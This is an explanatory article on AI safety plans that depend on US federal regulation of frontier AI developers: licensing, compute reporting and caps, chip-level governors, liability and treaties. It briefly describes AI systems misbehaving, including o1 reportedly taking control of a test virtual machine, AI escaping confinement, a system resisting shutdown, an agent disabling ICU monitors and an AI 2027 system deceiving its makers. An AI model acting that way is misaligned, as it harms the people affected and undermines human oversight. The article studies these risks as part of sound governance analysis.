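# AI transition plans that relied on US federal regulation of frontier developers

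## The plans and the federal powers they counted on

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying, and since 2024 researchers, campaigners and one of those companies have published plans for getting through its arrival safely. Five of these plans give the US federal government a central role, partly because it could regulate most of the field by regulating a dozen firms. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. So is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they train on.

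The federal premise is the assumption that the US government will use its authority either to impose binding rules on frontier developers or to lead a treaty that does. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on this assumption, as does *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. Anthropic has sent a series of requests to Congress and the White House. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, the outcome depends on an "Oversight Committee" of officials and company executives.

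The plans differ greatly in ambition, but they all call for some mix of four federal actions. Licensing requires developers to get government permission before they train, run or release a model. Mandatory evaluation means that the law requires tests for dangerous abilities. Compute reporting requires companies to tell the government about large training runs and large clusters of AI chips. Treaty leadership means that the United States proposes, negotiates and enforces an international agreement.

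### What each act takes in US law

A US federal agency has only the powers Congress has granted it. So a president who wants an agency to act must either find the power in an existing statute or ask Congress for a new one, which has to pass both chambers and usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

A full licensing regime needs the new statute. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, examines whether existing powers could support a regime for licensing AI hardware, training and release. Its short answer is "no", though a determined president could put part of such a regime in place. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry in the interests of national defence, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the government could allot scarce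 AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions. But using the Act to hold an industry back would have been new, and no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War ended. Even during the COVID-19 emergency, officials used the Act's milder power over contract priorities to get masks and ventilators made.

Export controls are a stronger power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without the usual rulemaking. It sent one to Nvidia on 26 August 2022 to cover sales of certain chips to China and Russia. According to HSF Kramer's client note *License to model* (2026), BIS is using such letters more often. The controls can also apply within the United States, since an "export" can include showing a controlled item to a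 foreign national there. LawAI noted in 2024 that BIS could in theory apply these controls to AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied them to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the outcome "de facto licensing".

Export rules are still a poor substitute for the licensing agency the planners have in mind. They generally exempt published material, so a developer that posts its model openly online may fall outside them. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as unconstitutional restraints on speech. A statute written specifically to license models would not end the litigation either. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) groups the likely challenges to such a law under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It finds procedural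 due process a real constraint, because the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

Mandatory evaluation of every frontier developer also needs Congress. Without it, the president can order agencies to put safety conditions into federal contracts. Courts require only a "reasonably close nexus" between such an order and economical, efficient purchasing, and LawAI thought AI safety conditions would probably pass that test. A contract could even forbid a company to release a large model that no one had reviewed, but companies can avoid such conditions by turning down federal contracts. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices and settle on terms that include outside audits, but only one company at a time, and LawAI considered this a stop-gap. Testing by agreement needs no new legal power, so governments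 tend to start there.

Compute reporting is the one measure a president can order more or less alone. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act authorises the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and BIS has long used it to survey defence-related industries. Critics of using it on AI developers objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI found that argument legally dubious but conceded that open-ended peacetime reporting was unusual, since earlier surveys had been one-off. Congress last renewed the Act in 2019, for six years, so any plan that relied on it beyond September 2025 also relied on Congress to renew it again.

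Under treaty leadership, the president negotiates the treaty, and the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent. Presidents often avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement instead. Neither instrument does much to a private company by itself. If the United States promises China that no American firm will train above some limit, officials generally need a domestic law before they can enforce that limit against a firm. A treaty plan therefore usually implicitly depends on a licensing statute or something close to one.

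### Washington in 2023 and 2024

Federal regulation of frontier developers seemed more plausible in 2023 than it may now. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The law firm Pillsbury listed the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the supporters of a federal AI agency. It also noted calls for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. On international regulation, Altman said, "I think the US should lead here and do things first," but added that only something global would be effective, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

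In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to test their models internally and externally before release. Eight more companies signed in September. That month Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published a framework for an AI law. The first of its five pillars, as listed by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Opening a hearing on the framework, Blumenthal said, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). The framework was a set of principles for later bills. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy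 documents, records it as proposed and never enacted.

The executive branch went further on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from two groups. Companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models", or intending to, had to describe their training activities, say who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

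Compute thresholds determined who the order covered. The threshold for models was 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (FLOP/s), roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster at that threshold would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at its maximum rate, and longer in practice.

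Section 4.2 required companies to report on compute and some test results, but it fell far short of licensing because the order gave no official the power to refuse a training run or block a release. It also did not clearly require companies to run tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance, they had to report the results of whatever red-teaming they had done on a list of dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication.

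The AI Safety Institute was responsible for the testing. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, and it has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

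Only the reporting requirement had legal force, and it applied to very few firms. Regulators could not enforce the voluntary commitments, the Senate framework never became law, and the Institute could test only what companies chose to show it. BIS implemented the reporting requirement through a mandatory survey, issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports. BIS estimated in the proposal (Federal Register, 2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Comments closed on 11 October 2024, about three months before the underlying order was revoked.

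The threshold had a further weakness, which some of the plans share because they use the same kind of trigger. The month BIS made its proposal, OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better answers by using more computation while it works on a question. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss a vetoed California bill with the same 10^26 threshold. They judge that o1's smaller sibling, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen below it, although it beat many frontier models at coding. They would rather regulate companies by how much they spend on AI research or computing, but a regulator would still need the authority to apply that test.

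### The five plans and the removal test

| Plan | Author | Date | Main federal act | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) | October 2024 | Licensing | No superintelligence for 20 years |
| Anthropic's legislative requests | Anthropic | From October 2024 | Mandatory evaluation and disclosure | Development continues under outside checks |
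| *Keep the Future Human* | Anthony Aguirre | March 2025 | Licensing under a cap on computing power | No AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent until it is provably controllable |
| *AI 2027*, "slowdown" ending | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Case-by-case control of the leading developer, then a deal with China | A safer system replaces one that deceives its makers |
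| Draft international agreement | MIRI's technical governance team | November 2025 | Treaty leadership | A halt to progress towards superintelligence |

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Only *A Narrow Path* and the first of Anthropic's requests came before that. Both were written while a reporting duty was in force and a testing institute was signing agreements. It was reasonable to treat these as a floor to build on, though the step from reporting to licensing was always a large one. The later plans had no such floor, and whatever their other faults, they did not simply rest on a mistaken belief that the government was willing to regulate. In *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, Aguirre calls the 2023 order "now-rescinded" and proposes a stricter version of it, with registration from 10^25 FLOP. The industry's tone had changed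 as well. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told senators in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

A plan can forecast that the federal government will act, recommend that it act, or depend on its acting. If the government refuses, the forecast is wrong, but the recommendation may still be good advice. A plan depends on federal action if its later steps require it. Without that action, such a plan achieves nothing, even if its advice was sound and its author was candid about the odds. *AI 2027* is mainly a forecast, and it says that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The other four plans are mainly recommendations. Whether a plan is a forecast or a recommendation does not determine how much of it would still work if the federal government refused to act.

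One way to test whether a plan depended on a federal step is to remove that step and see which later ones stop. A later step stops if it relied on something only the federal act supplied, such as legal authority over a company, information about what the company is doing, or an American signature on an agreement. Without the 2023 order's reporting duty, for example, officials hear about a 10^26 FLOP training run only if the developer chooses to tell them, so they cannot reliably apply any rule that starts at that threshold. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue, because they relied on the companies' consent rather than on the reports.

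## A Narrow Path and its federal licensing agency

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, while Executive Order 14110 was still in force. The group opposes superintelligence rather than AI in general. Andrea Miotti, the group's director and a co-author of the paper, describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans across a general range of tasks". *A Narrow Path* assumes that such a system could cause human extinction, and looks for a response that would hold off the danger for at least 20 years and leave the world stable afterwards.

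### The case for a 20-year halt

Nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and Miotti thinks this is largely because the necessary science doesn't exist. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview about the plan, he discusses scaling laws, the observed relationships between computing power and a model's performance. From these, a developer can tell that a bigger training run will probably produce a more capable model, but not which abilities will appear or how strong they will be. He compares the situation to the study of heat before thermometers, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noted the difference.

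Miotti also doubts that current safety training will carry over to much stronger systems. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. He likens this to training an animal you don't understand with candy and a stick. This training reveals little about what the model has learned or how it will act in new situations. Even if one company found a way to control superintelligence, it could not stop a competitor from releasing a system without those controls, so he wants governments to act.

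The 20-year period is partly what Miotti calls "a forcing function", because a fixed length of time makes planners ask whether a set of measures would last that long. It is also his guess at how long governments need to build new institutions and scientists need to lay the foundations, allowing for some delays. He put superintelligence three to 15 years away if nobody intervened. The lower figure came from Sam Altman, and the upper one assumed that scaling would stall but algorithms would keep improving. The 20-year figure does not come from a calculation, and Miotti acknowledged that some people find it too short and others too long. He expected other AI development to continue throughout the period and to automate most labour.

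### Three phases

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws that stop anyone from building superintelligence. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that rivalry between countries does not undo those laws. Phase 2, Flourishing, uses the time gained to develop a science of intelligence and, eventually, powerful AI that people can control.

The first of Phase 0's four conditions is that AIs must not improve other AIs, since a system that could do so might quickly outgrow any limit regulators set. To avoid banning ordinary programming tools, the plan applies this rule only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation rather than by writing them line by line. Miotti's clearest example of a violation is GPT-4 helping substantially to develop GPT-5. Developers could still use AI to transcribe a meeting, and Nvidia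 could still use it to design chips. Miotti acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work, and he would leave the hard cases to the courts.

As soon as *A Narrow Path* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that this condition would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the definition of found systems limited the condition to "a very small subset of all AI activities". The next question was whether the definition covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. It seems to, since developers obtain all such models by optimisation. The authors still have a point, because the rule restricts what people do with those models and leaves most uses alone, but it forbids a use that frontier developers particularly value.

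Under the second condition, an AI must not be able to break out of the environment its developers confine it to. Miotti's example is OpenAI's o1. During testing, OpenAI gave the model a computer security challenge that turned out to be broken. By Miotti's account, o1 gained control of the virtual machine that hosted the challenge, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It never left the server, and people disagree about whether this counts as a breakout. Miotti wants outside inspectors, rather than the company, to settle such disputes.

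The third condition rules out "unbounded" AIs, which are systems that developers cannot show in advance to lack particular dangerous abilities. A program trained only to find cancer in scans is easy to bound, as is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. To bound a general model's ability in chemistry, a developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out from the other data. Miotti thinks developers could bound general systems in principle but says it "just hasn't been done". On a strict reading, this condition would have kept every general-purpose model of 2024 off the market.

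The last condition limits general intelligence. Nobody has a measure of that, so the plan uses computing power as a proxy. Miotti concedes that the proxy is imperfect, since a compute threshold can miss models such as o1 and any that owe their ability to better algorithms. He therefore proposes that regulators also compare AIs with human remote workers on the same tasks, and treat any AI that does better as if it had crossed the compute threshold. Governments would first have to develop this test, and Miotti expects the early attempts to be imperfect. The order of the phases is somewhat awkward, because Phase 0 bans a level of intelligence that scientists would only learn to measure properly in Phase 2.

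For Phase 1, ControlAI borrows from nuclear arms control. An International AI Safety Commission, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each member had a working licensing regime. With a cap on the computing power of each data centre, inspectors could calculate how long a country that cheated would need to train a forbidden model, and so how long other countries would have to respond. Nuclear agreements use a similar measure, called "breakout time". Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. Inspectors could visit them, and later the chips might verify that a training run had a licence.

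A second body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would give countries a reason to join. Under military-grade security, it would do more advanced research than private companies could legally do. It would share what it had proven safe with the signatories. When the interviewer asked how the United States and China would agree to this, Miotti pointed to the nuclear agency, the ban on biological weapons and the rapid prohibition of human cloning. He said the alternative to cooperation was war between nuclear powers. He also said that when major governments, "especially governments like the US", decide to do something, "it gets done".

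### The agency in the US brief

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* turns Phase 0 into a proposal for Congress. The brief is undated and still calls the federal testing body the AI Safety Institute. ControlAI wants Congress to turn the institute from a body that runs voluntary tests into a regulator, establish it permanently in statute, move it out of the Commerce Department and rename it the US AI Security Institute.

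The agency would resemble the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate a panel of commissioners with staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. The president would pick the chair. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for the agency, as they help to pay for the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI would accept placing the agency in Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a coordinating body of several departments. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because the legal restrictions on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US companies.

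The agency would issue three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needs it | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of large models | A training run above 10^25 FLOP | Submit detailed plans for managing risk, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | Capacity above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track hardware and verify who the customers are |
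| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | A new application or a modified model | Declare the purposes and the sectors of use |

The compute threshold for training runs is one-tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and the threshold for computing clusters is one-thousandth of the order's.

Four prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. They match the conditions of Phase 0: no superintelligent AIs, no unbounded AIs, no breakouts and no AIs improving AIs. The US brief states the second one backwards, forbidding a system unless its developer "cannot" make a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system will not use dangerous abilities. ControlAI's version for governments in general, also called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, correctly forbids developing or deploying a system without a safety case. The ban on breakouts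 also covers access to outside systems "even with authorisation" if the regulator considers the access unsafe, so it could apply to an ordinary AI agent whose owner has let it use the internet.

An expert AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model or application. In the version for other governments, a regulator could also delete a developer's AI systems and pursue the developer under criminal law if it broke the prohibitions. ControlAI left those two powers out of the US brief.

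### One model and three licences

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how the scheme would work, because Meta disclosed the computation and hardware used to train it. Meta released the model in July 2024 after training it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

That is nearly four times the threshold for a training licence, so Meta would have had to apply before it started. The application would have had to explain how Meta would manage the model's risks and shut the model down if those risks became unacceptable. The 2023 order did not require a report on a run of this size.

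The data centre would also have needed a compute licence, because the threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is equivalent to only about 100 H100s and Meta used 160 times as many. The low threshold makes sense as a guard against secret training. A data centre exactly at the threshold would need 100 million seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations at its maximum rate, and longer in practice. Anyone who wanted to train a licensable model faster than that on one site would need a data centre the agency already knew about.

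The application licence applies when someone builds a product. Suppose a software company adapts Llama to summarise patients' records. It would declare that purpose and its sector, health care, and would still need any approvals health regulators require. A second, very similar product would get automatic approval. If retraining made the model much better at hacking, for example, the agency would review it again. ControlAI intended this licence partly for members of Congress who would rather regulate AI sector by sector, since a developer could not get a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then sell it for everything else.

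The agency would have had little control over Llama after release, however, because Meta published the model's weights. Anyone could download and modify them, including people in countries that required no such licence. The agency would have had to act during training or just before release. Miotti opposes the open release of sufficiently powerful models for this reason. He also argues that it threatens privacy, because governments will need more surveillance to contain dangerous systems the more widely they spread.

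GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted over 30 worldwide. A US agency would have handled somewhat fewer, but even licensing all of them would have meant little more than one training licence a month. Compute licences would probably create far more work, because many universities and ordinary companies run a hundred advanced chips. Application licences could number in the thousands unless the agency approved most of them automatically. The scheme would thus put a considerable burden on businesses that are nowhere near building superintelligence, which could make it harder to pass than a law aimed only at a dozen frontier developers.

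### Red-teaming the treaty

In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to look for weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. One entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), recommended changes but acknowledged that even these would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer praised it for noticing problems including countries' lack of much incentive to join the treaty as Phase 0 described it.

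Another entrant considered how the treaty would work in China and reached a similar conclusion about incentives. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politics, which a one-party state is unlikely to create. Local officials might also protect a successful AI company in their region. The entrant cited China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A company could train several models below the compute threshold, get each past an audit, and then merge them. China's interest in complying might fade once it could make its own advanced chips. Only Phase 1 of the plan deals with countries that break their promises, and the treaty system is supposed to be in place by then.

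The entrant based a remedy on China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside regulators that answer to the government. A treaty could drop the requirement that regulators be independent, and instead require that they be competent and that outsiders can verify their work. This seems sensible, and Miotti's proposals for inspections and chip-level checks already partly provide for it. The timing of incentives is harder to fix. GUARD is the main reward for joining, but it belongs to Phase 1, so governments would have to accept the burdens of Phase 0 before seeing any of the benefits. The entrant also thought the United States and its leading AI companies might be a bigger obstacle than China at the time.

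### Without the federal agency

If Congress never creates the agency, other countries can still pass nearly all of the same law. ControlAI's version for other governments has the same thresholds, prohibitions and three licences, and ControlAI has proposed them to the UK. In Britain, a regulator could license every large data centre, refuse permission for dangerous training runs and make it a crime to build superintelligence.

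The application licence would give a national regulator the most influence over foreign developers. An American developer that wanted British companies to build on its model would have to satisfy the British regulator, even if it had trained the model in Texas. If the regulator refused, the developer would lose some customers but could keep training and using the model at home. Losing the British market may matter little to a company that believes it is close to superintelligence.

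Other measures achieve very little while American developers remain unlicensed. A foreign training licence does not apply to a training run in the United States. A foreign regulator also cannot enforce the ban on AIs improving AIs, because that work happens inside companies it has no right to inspect. Limits on data centres fail because the time the world has to react depends on the largest cluster outside the rules. Restricting unlicensed British sites to 100 chips adds no time if an American company can use 100,000. A system that escaped from an American data centre could also reach British computers over the internet, whatever British law required of developers.

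The 20-year halt therefore fails. Phase 0 is supposed to prevent "anyone" from developing superintelligence, and one capable developer outside the licensing system is enough to defeat it. Phase 1 suffers too because, as Miotti himself notes, a country that has accepted limits and sees others "rushing ahead" will ask why it is holding back. A coalition of middle powers could still found the International AI Safety Commission and inspect its own members, but most of the companies the commission was meant to restrain would be outside its jurisdiction. Advanced AI would be a weak reward for joining GUARD if American companies already sold something better. Scientists could pursue the research in Phase 2 anywhere, but without the 20 years the plan was meant to give them.

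A Narrow Path has no substitute for US law, but a federal agency would not be enough on its own. Miotti stresses that a solution adopted by every company in one country does nothing about a developer in another, so the plan also needs China to take part.

ControlAI's later campaign makes the plan less dependent on Washington at first, but the plan still needs US agreement eventually. *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence, then briefing lawmakers, officials, journalists and others in every country and asking them to take a public position. Individual countries would legislate first and then build pressure for a treaty, so none has to wait for the United States to lead. In a UK pilot lasting less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties backed the campaign, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. Their support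 has not yet produced a law. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026 were still calling for licensing requirements. Some British lawmakers now want a ban on superintelligence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans, and Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce one in the US Senate. The campaign could continue through a long refusal in Washington and make a treaty easier to negotiate if that refusal ended. But ControlAI accepts that countries "must ultimately agree to enforce international rules", and those rules cannot stop American developers until the United States agrees to apply them.

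## Keep the Future Human and its cap on computing power

Anthony Aguirre also wants to prevent superintelligence, but he would use computer chips and lawsuits as well as a licensing agency. He is co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 asking AI companies to pause for six months, though none did. *Keep the Future Human* came out on 5 March 2025, about six weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's order.

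*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (doing them well). Full AGI would combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. This is more specific than the common definition, "human-level AI", which doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. Aguirre thinks nobody should build full AGI until they can guarantee that it is safe and controllable, and he is even more opposed to building superintelligence, which could outperform whole companies or countries.

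In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Aguirre compares people controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. The company might look after the fern, but the fern would have no say. AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to help control the next. Aguirre replies that the fern could recruit a kindergartner, who recruits a first-grader, and so on up to the chief executive, and the fern still wouldn't control General Motors. The analogy doesn't prove his point, and a company could reply that its researchers can check some of the work at each step, which a fern can't. If Aguirre is right, no country gains power by winning the race to superintelligence. His plan needs the United States and China each to reach that conclusion for themselves.

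### Tool AI

Aguirre would still allow a great deal of AI, which he calls "Tool AI". These systems lack at least one of the three properties, or people can reliably control them. AlphaFold is highly intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. A biologist could also use a reasonably competent general assistant to run AlphaFold. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes combining such parts into larger systems that people can monitor, with no single part close to AGI.

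For the more autonomous tools, Aguirre wants a guarantee of control, meaning a probability that control will fail and a reason to believe that number. Engineers already provide such figures in other safety-critical fields. The best support for the number would be a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove such properties for short programs, but nobody can yet do so for a large AI model.

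He accepts that cures for diseases would arrive later without AGI, and his answer to whether people could manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". He admits on the podcast that the three properties tend to come together. Developers who make a system more intelligent often find it useful to make it more general, and general systems tend to become more autonomous. A company trying to build a better tool could therefore drift towards AGI.

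### Counting and capping computation

Keep the Future Human proposes four measures in *How to not build AGI*: compute oversight, compute caps, enhanced liability and tiered safety standards. Compute oversight would require developers to report the computation they use to train and run any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographically verified total to each output.

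Aguirre's counting rules are stricter than the usual ones. A model's total includes every computation that could have affected it, so the total for a small model trained on a large one's outputs includes the large one's total. The rules also seem to close the merging loophole in ControlAI's scheme, because a merged model's total would include the totals of all the models that went into it. But trial models that a person decides to discard don't count, so a company could use a lot of computing power on experiments without it counting toward the cap.

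The second measure caps the total computation behind any output at 10^27 FLOP and an AI system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. At that speed, a system would perform 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The cap would also limit how long an AI agent could work without human intervention, because the total covers running a model as well as training it, and the count restarts only when a person significantly changes the input. If training used half the allowance, an agent running at full speed, with each step building on the last, would reach the cap after 58 days without such a change. Aguirre doesn't draw attention to this limit, but it fits his aim of keeping people involved.

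### The example in Appendix B

In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce the caps. It has four steps.

The first is a pause, in which the US executive branch cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. The last group is smaller than it sounds, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of advanced AI chips. American officials also urge other countries to do the same and warn that the US pause may end if those countries refuse.

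*Keep the Future Human* calls for the United States to add oversight and licensing within about a year, by executive order or through an existing agency. Developers would have to register all training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a federal database. Chip makers that operate in the United States or sell to its government would have to build controls into their hardware and software. Any high-speed cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and its operators would have to report how much computation the hardware had performed. The 10^18 FLOP/s threshold is ten times the one ControlAI sets for a compute licence.

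Third, the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members impose chip rules at least as strict as the American ones. Export controls deny the best hardware to countries that stay out, and members get technical help.

In the last step, the chips report directly to the international agency as well as to their operators. The agency and the member countries agree on limits, which become law in each country. The agency can lower the cap if better algorithms make it too high, or raise it if developers can prove that larger systems are safe.

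A president might be able to impose the registration rule without Congress, as Biden did with reporting requirements. The chip rules are a form of licensing, so they would probably need legislation, and Aguirre doesn't name an existing statute that would support them. The opening pause is only a request, which a company could refuse.

### How a chip asks for permission

Each chip would sign messages with a built-in secret cryptographic key that nobody can extract. The governor would send the chip a licence for a certain amount of computation. After using that up, the chip would report back and request another, and it would stop if none arrived. This would shut the chips down without anyone having to reach a power switch, which could matter if the system running on them were trying to prevent a shutdown.

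If each licence allowed a cluster 10^24 operations, a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would use one up in 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. A training run would reach the cap after 1,000 licences, and the governor would not issue another.

The seller of the chips would be the governor by default, but several parties could share the job. A chip might need signatures from three of five governors, for instance, so that no one country could approve a large run alone. Chips could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. A governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within a millisecond of the request, the chip can be no more than 150 kilometres away.

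Aguirre says that Nvidia's H100 already has the hardware for a first version, and he compares the system to the lock that disables a stolen iPhone. The governor would have access to the chips' locations and how much they compute, but not to the data or the model. The comparison makes the scheme look somewhat stronger than it is, because a phone's lock mostly protects the owner from a thief, whereas these controls would restrain the owner, who keeps the chips in a private building and may have a government's help in defeating them. Aguirre expects robust versions to need new generations of chips.

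### The largest models and the cap

In March 2025 no company had trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, as Aguirre noted in a footnote. A pause at that level would not have interrupted any existing product. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be almost at the cap. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates that its training took nearly 10^27 calculations, more than 50 million times the total for GPT-1. The figure has to be estimated because the large AI companies don't publish the details. Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (2026) attributes it to the New York Times.

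Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run a year after Astra would use nearly five times the cap. The cap would have restricted no developer in early 2025 but would now block the next generation of models, so companies have much more reason to oppose it.

The speed limit roughly equals the capacity of 100,000 H100s, which Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives as the size of a typical AI data centre. Epoch AI puts the largest known one at about 700,000. The speed limit applies to running a model, so a developer could still train on the larger site. At full speed, 10^27 operations would take less than 17 days there. In practice it would take longer, but an agency that relied on quarterly reports could easily miss the whole run, which makes the chip-level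 permission essential to the cap.

### Strict liability and its exceptions

Aguirre expects the full regulatory system to take years, so he wants liability in place first. Developers and hosts of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm their systems caused even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. American law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as transporting explosives. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could sue any responsible company for the full amount, and the companies would have to divide the cost among themselves.

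If an AI agent managing a hospital's computers switched off the monitors in intensive care and a patient was harmed, the patient's family would usually have to prove under ordinary rules that someone was careless. That is difficult when nobody can explain why the model did it. Under Aguirre's proposed rules, the family would have to prove only that the agent caused the harm. They could then claim full damages from either the developer or the company hosting the model. The hospital, as the user, would not face the stricter standard.

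Companies could return to ordinary liability through several "safe harbours". These cover systems that are weak, narrow or passive, systems with a strong enough guarantee of safety, and systems that use at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. To qualify, a developer would usually submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor, but for the last group credible estimates of the computation would be enough. The hospital agent's developer might qualify by limiting the agent to a fixed set of maintenance tasks.

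Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre thinks fines alone mean little to such large companies. Judges could order a company to stop a dangerous project before it hurt anyone. He hopes these measures would persuade companies not to build AGI until they could control it, but he concedes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public". The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent for a company that expects either to succeed or to cause a disaster so large that nobody could sue afterwards.

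### Five risk tiers

The long-term regulatory system would sort AI into five tiers, with separate requirements for training and release.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | No requirement | Depends on the risk and use; possibly a safety case |
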